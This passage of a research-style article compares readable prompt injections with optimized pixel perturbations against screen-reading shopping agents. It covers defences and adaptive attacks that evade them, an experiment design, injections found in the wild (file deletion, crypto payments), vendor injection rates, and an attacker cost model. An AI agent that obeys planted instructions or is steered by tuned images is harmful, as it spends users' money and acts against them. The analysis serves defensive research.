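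Nguyen and colleagues compared the defences on four older open-weight models against four kinds of pixel attack, each tuned on the undefended model. DiffPure, an earlier method, adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to redraw it. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of the model's normal test performance that remains.

| Model | No defence | DiffPure | GTM | AVERT |
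|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.1% / 100% | 0.0% / 68.5% | 1.8% / 90.4% | 0.6% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.1% / 100% | 0.0% / 67.5% | 0.6% / 91.2% | 0.2% / 98.0% |
| LLaVA-Llama-2-13B | 90.1% / 100% | 0.0% / 89.3% | 0.1% / 80.3% | 0.1% / 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 87.8% / 100% | 0.0% / 69.1% | 0.1% / 95.4% | 0.3% / 98.5% |

DiffPure reduced performance most on documents, charts and web pages, because redrawing an image erases fine text. GTM typically reduced it most on web pages dense with text. Screen-reading agents depend on this kind of material, so the averages probably understate how much performance they would lose.

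An attacker who knows about AVERT can succeed more often than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues tuned photos on Qwen2-VL so that the attacker's intended answer would survive the removal of the suspicious directions. Against AVERT, these photos succeeded 25.8% of the time on questions the attacker hadn't seen and 22.9% when tuned for one question. That is a real weakness, but the same photos worked 75 to 84% of the time without a defence. When the team also tuned the photos to pass the checks, success against AVERT was 0.0% and 14.6% respectively, but these photos seldom worked even on an undefended model.

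The attacks in these tests force a particular output, such as a string, an advertisement or a tool call. If a photo makes the model mistake one lamp for another, the model still answers the shopper's question, so the check with unrelated questions would probably miss the attack. That check may also miss the photos WebMirage uses to induce clicks, since they seldom had any effect when the listing was irrelevant to the request. Comparison with clean images could still catch both kinds of photo, but it may work less well on printed commands because clean pictures contain lettering too. The unrelated questions might expose a command that demands the same reply every time, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test readable injections.

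### An experiment that would settle it

Each study so far has tested one or two combinations of training and attack. The table shows the results closest to answering this question, and a dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

| Training | Adaptive readable injection | White-box pixels | Transferred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% (tool calls, Qwen3.6-27B) | 86–90% (four models) | 28–34% (jailbreaks, two LLaVA models) |
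| Readable injections | 0% (same test) | – | – |
| Pixels | – | 58%, down from 82% (phone agent) | 15–24% (same test) |
| Both | – | – | – |

The figures come from different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the only comparable ones are the before-and-after pairs in the white-box and transfer columns and the pair for readable injections. A single group could fill the whole grid with four copies of one open-weight vision-language model. The first would get no further training, the second would train on readable injections found by search, the third on pixel attacks, and the fourth on half of each set, so that the mixture couldn't do better just by including more examples. Sansoterra and colleagues built their mixed set this way, and it gave the best results on the 4B model in all three jailbreak tests, which is some reason to hope that mixing wouldn't reduce the benefits.

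SecPO's loss would also suit training against optimized pixels, because it doesn't require the attack to contain an instruction. It uses a good reply, a bad reply and the original model's behaviour on the clean input. For a tuned photo, the clean input is the photo before tuning, and the good reply is the original model's response to it. The bad reply could be a forced click or a description of a lamp that isn't in the photo. Finding the attacks should also be easier than in SecPO, since an optimizer can follow the gradient on pixels instead of relying on language models to propose wordings.

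The attacks need to be generated separately for each copy of the model. Replaying a photo tuned on the untrained model against a trained one measures transfer between closely related models, and the trained model can resist old photos while remaining vulnerable to new ones. The white-box attacker should therefore tune photos on each copy, including through any pixel defence it has. The transferred photos should be tuned on several unrelated model families, with a robust encoder among the surrogates. For readable injections, the attacker should search for new wordings against each copy, as Repeat-After-Me does.

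The experimenters would also have to report results separately for photos that act as instructions, photos that force a click and photos that change what the lamp looks like, because an average could hide a complete success on one and a complete failure on another. They should also test each copy without an attack, on tasks that include small type, prices and product comparisons, since a model could resist attacks only because it can't read the page.

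When a model appears robust to optimized pixels, experimenters should also test it with larger perturbation budgets. Training sometimes damages the gradients that an attacker follows, so the optimizer gets stuck even though the model is no harder to fool. With a large enough budget the attack has to succeed, because the attacker could replace the photo with a different one. If success stays near zero at 64/255 and beyond, the experimenters should suspect the optimizer.

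Two hundred tasks per cell would be enough for the main comparison. A measured rate of 50% would then be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and if no attack succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Tuning 200 photos for one model would take two and a half hours on one GPU at the 45 seconds per photo that Qian and Kang needed. Photos that have to work at changing positions take longer, and 200 of them would take more than eight days on one GPU at the hour per image that Dai and colleagues reported.

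The deciding test is how well white-box pixel attacks work on a model trained against readable injections. If they succeeded about as often as on an untrained model for every aim, semantic training would defend only against words. The likeliest outcome seems to be a large drop for instruction-like photos and none for the others, because the training teaches the model to reject instructions and the other photos contain none. If forced clicks also succeeded less often, the training would have to be doing more than teaching the model to recognize commands, and developers could reasonably postpone the more expensive work on pixels. The lamp seller could still use a photo that makes a plain lamp look like brass, and the relevant results for that attack are those of the model trained on pixels.

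## Which threat matters more for agents in use?

The lamp seller can't choose which agents visit the marketplace. Some run on closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, some on an open-weight model that the seller can identify and download, and others on a model the seller can't identify. Readable text is the bigger threat to agents on closed or unidentified models. When the seller knows the open-weight model, both attacks can succeed most of the time, and pixel perturbations become the bigger threat wherever someone checks the images.

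### Three kinds of deployment

| | Closed model | Known open-weight model | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Queries through a subscription | The weights, and the agent's code if it is public | Only the page |
| Cost of readable text | Up to hundreds of paid queries | The same search on the attacker's own computer | A search on some other model, then a blind try |
| Cost of a tuned image | Tuning on several open models, with poor odds of forcing a command | About a minute to an hour of GPU time | Same as for a closed model |
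| Placement | Text works best at the top of a large image | A thumbnail is enough for pixels | The image must work wherever it lands |
| Chance that someone notices | High for text, low for pixels | High for text, low for pixels | High for text, low for pixels |
| Bigger threat now | Readable text | Pixels if someone checks images, otherwise about even | Readable text |

On a closed model, the seller has little space for injected text. The dictated replies that Chen and colleagues printed on document images worked best along the top. On the left side, they triggered the tool call 1% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, 14% on GPT-5.5 and 36% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 12-pixel letters at the top, the rates were 12% on Opus 4.7 and 34% on GPT-5.5. A thumbnail 200 pixels wide fits about thirty such letters on a line, enough for "choose this lamp" but not for a tool call with all its arguments. Someone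 who sends an agent whole documents is therefore much better able to use this attack than the seller. The company that runs the model also receives every query, so hundreds of near-identical images from one account could expose the attacker.

Pixel attacks rank second here because nobody has yet shown that a tuned photo changes what a closed shopping agent buys.

If the agent runs on a known open-weight model, the seller can prepare in private, and either attack usually works. The pixel attack takes more preparation. Han and colleagues needed pictures of competing products, a rough idea of the site's layout, and an average of 441 passes over simulated pages per tuning run. But a tuned photo gets past a marketplace's scan for printed commands. The website's owner has no moderator to get past, so printed text would work about as well for them.

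After clicking, the agent rarely undid the mistake itself. Of the SeeAct runs that went wrong after the click, 90.6% did so because of a page that didn't load, a blocking pop-up or a login.

If the seller doesn't know which model the agent uses, text has a large advantage, since any capable model can read the same English sentence. Chen and colleagues' printed lines were a little under half as successful on models the search had never queried, whereas Han and colleagues' photos rarely got clicks from an unrelated model family.

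### Why the head-to-head studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found that readable injected text was a much stronger attack than optimized pixel perturbations, while Han and colleagues found the reverse. Each group tested one attack under more favorable conditions than the other.

| Study | Readable attacker | Pixel attacker | Goal | Readable success | Pixel success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 1,600 queries to the target | Open surrogates, no weights or queries | An exact tool call | 47–100% | 0–10% |
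| Han and colleagues | One fixed template in the page's text | The target's weights and the agent's code | A click on the attacker's listing | 4.8–9.6% | 85.4–96.2% |

Three of the six models in the first row are open-weight, so an attacker could have downloaded them and tuned images on them directly. Chen and colleagues instead used other models as surrogates for their pixel attacks, because they wanted to know what works on a model reached only through a service. Their result is a good guide to closed agents but is of very little use for judging an agent whose weights the attacker has.

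The readable attack in the second row was adapted from EIA, an earlier method for stealing data that agents type into forms. Its words were in the page's code, so it didn't test text in an image, and nobody reworded them when they failed. Plain instructions did about as badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, averaging 8.7% across the six models. Dictating the reply raised that average to 31.7%, before any search. The 4.8% to 9.6% in the table is probably close to what an unprepared attacker would achieve and far below what a patient one could.

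The better-suited attack also depended on the attacker's goal. Perturbed pixels can bias an agent enough to change which of several suitable listings it chooses, but an exact tool call is easier to specify in readable text.

A third comparison has a similar problem. Dai and colleagues hid their attack in an advertisement and confined the printed command to the same small slot as the tuned image, so the two had equal space. But they let WebInject, a rival pixel attack, alter the entire page, and they removed the added input field that EIA normally relies on. They say they chose the settings that worked best for each rival, but the printed command's success also depends on its wording.

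A fair comparison on a known open-weight model would give both attackers the weights and the same computing time. The weights would also help the attacker who uses readable text. That attacker could measure how likely each wording makes the wanted reply, instead of seeing only whether the attack works, and so notice progress long before the first success.

### What has turned up outside the laboratory

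People are already planting readable injections. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection patterns. The archive adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google started with static sites such as blogs and forums and left social media for later. Most early hits were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

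The prompt injections that Google's researchers found on real web pages were mostly crude. The researchers attributed them mainly to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained instructions for any visiting assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine, which the researchers thought unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the starting number, that could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands.

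Later reports describe attackers who want money. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Such tools matter more than any single page because they let people use injections they couldn't write themselves.

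Injections are still rare. The crawl that Seip and colleagues cited found about one for every 78,000 web addresses. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million web responses for text aimed at AI agents. Headers are the technical lines a server sends before the page. She found 7,959 sites that sent such text, but only 30 injection attempts. Her employer sells security software for agents, so it had no reason to understate the number.

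These findings are weaker evidence about screen-reading agents than they first seem, because headers never appear on a screen and text hidden from human visitors usually doesn't appear in screenshots. A computer-use agent that works only from screenshots would miss much of this content, though a browser agent that also receives text from the page might not.

None of these reports concerns an optimized image, and a scan of page text couldn't find one. We therefore can't tell from them whether anyone has used tuned pixels against a working agent. Someone whose agent sends cryptocurrency to a stranger is likely to complain, but someone whose agent buys the wrong lamp because of a tuned photo may not realize anything went wrong. Even if both attacks were equally common, readable text would account for most of the incident reports.

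### What Anthropic measures before release

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in the system cards that accompany its new models, and the results depend heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported the results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and has since been superseded. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

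If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). It took up to 200, so the risk must vary between test cases, with some attacks succeeding quickly and others failing almost indefinitely. An attacker who can try many targets would do better to move on than to keep trying the same one.

Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that attacks on it as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), that model does as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation, but is more likely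 than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Fifteen attempts is a short test, since most of Chen and colleagues' successful searches on Opus 4.7 took hundreds of queries and would have counted as failures if stopped at 15. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The low rates are good news about ordinary attackers, but they are weaker evidence about attackers with the resources to make many more attempts.

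The rates also measure how often agents obey planted instructions, so a company choosing a model for a shopping agent couldn't tell from a 2% injection rate how the agent would handle a photo that makes a plain lamp look like brass.

### How many agents run on downloadable models

The pixel threat grows with the number of agents whose weights an attacker can get. The best recent evidence on adoption of open-weight models comes from a report published on November 20, 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their first finding is that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. They attribute the wide use to cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance.

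Its examples are large companies. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor measure of how many companies use these models.

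The companies named their base model, which helps an attacker. A seller who learns that an agent runs on customized Qwen can tune photos on ordinary Qwen, and Seip and Hein found that such photos often keep working on fine-tuned versions. A company blog post that mentions the model can reveal the same information.

How long a model stays in place also matters. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If someone publishes a photo attack on such a model in January, it may still work in June.

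These figures don't measure what share of screen-reading agents run on open weights. The committees looked only at Chinese models, so their count omits American and European ones and is too low. But answering support messages and writing code are different jobs from browsing a marketplace, and companies may well prefer closed models for agents that spend money. The share of agents on open weights is the biggest unknown in ranking the two threats, so it is worth calculating how much the ranking depends on it.

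### The cheapest route

Many security researchers doubt that attackers will bother with optimized pixel perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that security research on a set of attack rules should include at least one convincing example of a real system and a motivated attacker. They accepted research on future threats but favored situations that occur in the real world.

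According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry to look for attackers who computed gradients to build a real attack, and couldn't identify one. They summed up the result as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." A seller who can get the sale by putting a sentence in a product photo has no economic reason to rent a GPU to compute gradients.

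*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why gradient-based attacks are unattractive against software that detects network intruders. Attackers don't have the deployed model's gradients, outsiders can't query the system, and strict constraints on the inputs limit what an attacker can change. Only the first reason applies to a closed shopping agent, since anyone can subscribe and send it pictures, and a photo has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust. None of the reasons applies to an agent built on a known open-weight model, because the seller can also download the weights and run the agent as often as they like.

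An attacker can optimize an input without access to gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, checks how the detector responds and keeps whichever change helped most. The paper treats this as much the same strategy as a gradient attack, except that the changes are random rather than calculated. A seller with a subscription could alter a photo the same way, though it would take many more tries than a gradient attack.

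Pixel attacks also take less effort once somebody has built the tools. Han and colleagues have published their code, so the next attacker only has to run it and adapt it to a particular agent, which is much easier than inventing the attack.

The argument that attackers will choose the easiest method is convincing about the present but much less so about the future. It implies that they will use readable text for as long as it works. If developers block readable text, attackers would probably try ordinary-looking pop-ups and persuasive fake reviews before optimized pixels, because these need no technical skill and have already succeeded in public benchmarks. Optimized pixels become attractive to sellers when injected text no longer works, when the marketplace removes listings that contain it, or when the seller already knows which open model the agent uses.

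### A worked comparison

Suppose readable attacks succeed on 20% of closed agents and 80% of open-weight ones, while pixel attacks succeed on none of the closed agents and 52.5% of the open-weight ones. These rates are assumptions, though they have some basis. The 20% is close to the first-attempt rate on Opus 4.6. The 52.5% is the average a seller would get if half the open-weight agents ran the model the photo was tuned on, with 90% success, and the other half ran an unrelated model, with 15% success.

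Let p be the share of agents that run on open weights. The average success rates are then

readable: 0.20 × (1 − p) + 0.80 × p = 0.20 + 0.60p

pixels: 0 × (1 − p) + 0.525 × p = 0.525p

Readable text wins at every value of p, because it has a head start of 20 points and also rises faster. Now suppose developers train all their models against readable injections. Success drops to 2% on closed agents and 5% on open-weight ones, while the training leaves pixel attacks untouched, which is plausible but unproven. Readable text then succeeds at a rate of 0.02 + 0.03p, and pixels overtake it when

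0.525p > 0.02 + 0.03p, or p > 0.02 ÷ 0.495 ≈ 4%

| Open-weight share of agents | Readable text, before training | Readable text, after training | Pixels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 4% | 22.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 38.0% | 2.9% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

If a thousand agents visit the seller's listing and a hundred of them run on open weights, readable text captures about 260 before the training and 23 after it. The tuned photo captures about 52 before and after. Fifty-two sales would easily pay for an hour on a GPU, so in this example the seller prefers readable text before the training because it captures more agents, not because computing costs too much.

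Moderation could have the same effect as training. With the same thousand visitors and untrained models, a tuned photo would become the attacker's better choice once the marketplace stopped about 80% of the readable attacks (1 − 52.5 ÷ 260).

The 4% threshold depends on the assumptions behind it. If only one open-weight agent in ten ran the model the photo was tuned on, pixel success would fall to 22.5% and the threshold would rise to about 10%. If training against text also cut pixel success in half, to about 26%, the threshold would be nearly 9%. Both shares are still small enough that open-weight agents could plausibly exceed them.

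Success on closed models matters much more. If transferred photos worked on 3% of closed agents instead of none, optimized pixels would succeed more often than readable text after the training at every mix of open-weight and closed agents, even with no open-weight agents. A few percent is plausible, because the 0% comes from attacks designed to force exact commands rather than change what the model sees.

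The calculation also assumes that everyone installs the trained models. A company that runs a closed model can update it for all its customers at once, but a company that downloaded an open-weight model has to replace it itself, which can take months, as DoorDash's estimate shows. If closed models improved and open-weight agents stayed as they were, readable text would remain the more successful attack at every mix of the two, because it would still succeed against 80% of the open-weight agents. With these numbers, more than 37% of open-weight agents would have to run trained models before a tuned photo beat text against open-weight agents overall. If half of them did, pixel attacks would succeed more often across all agents only once open-weight agents made up about 17% of the total.
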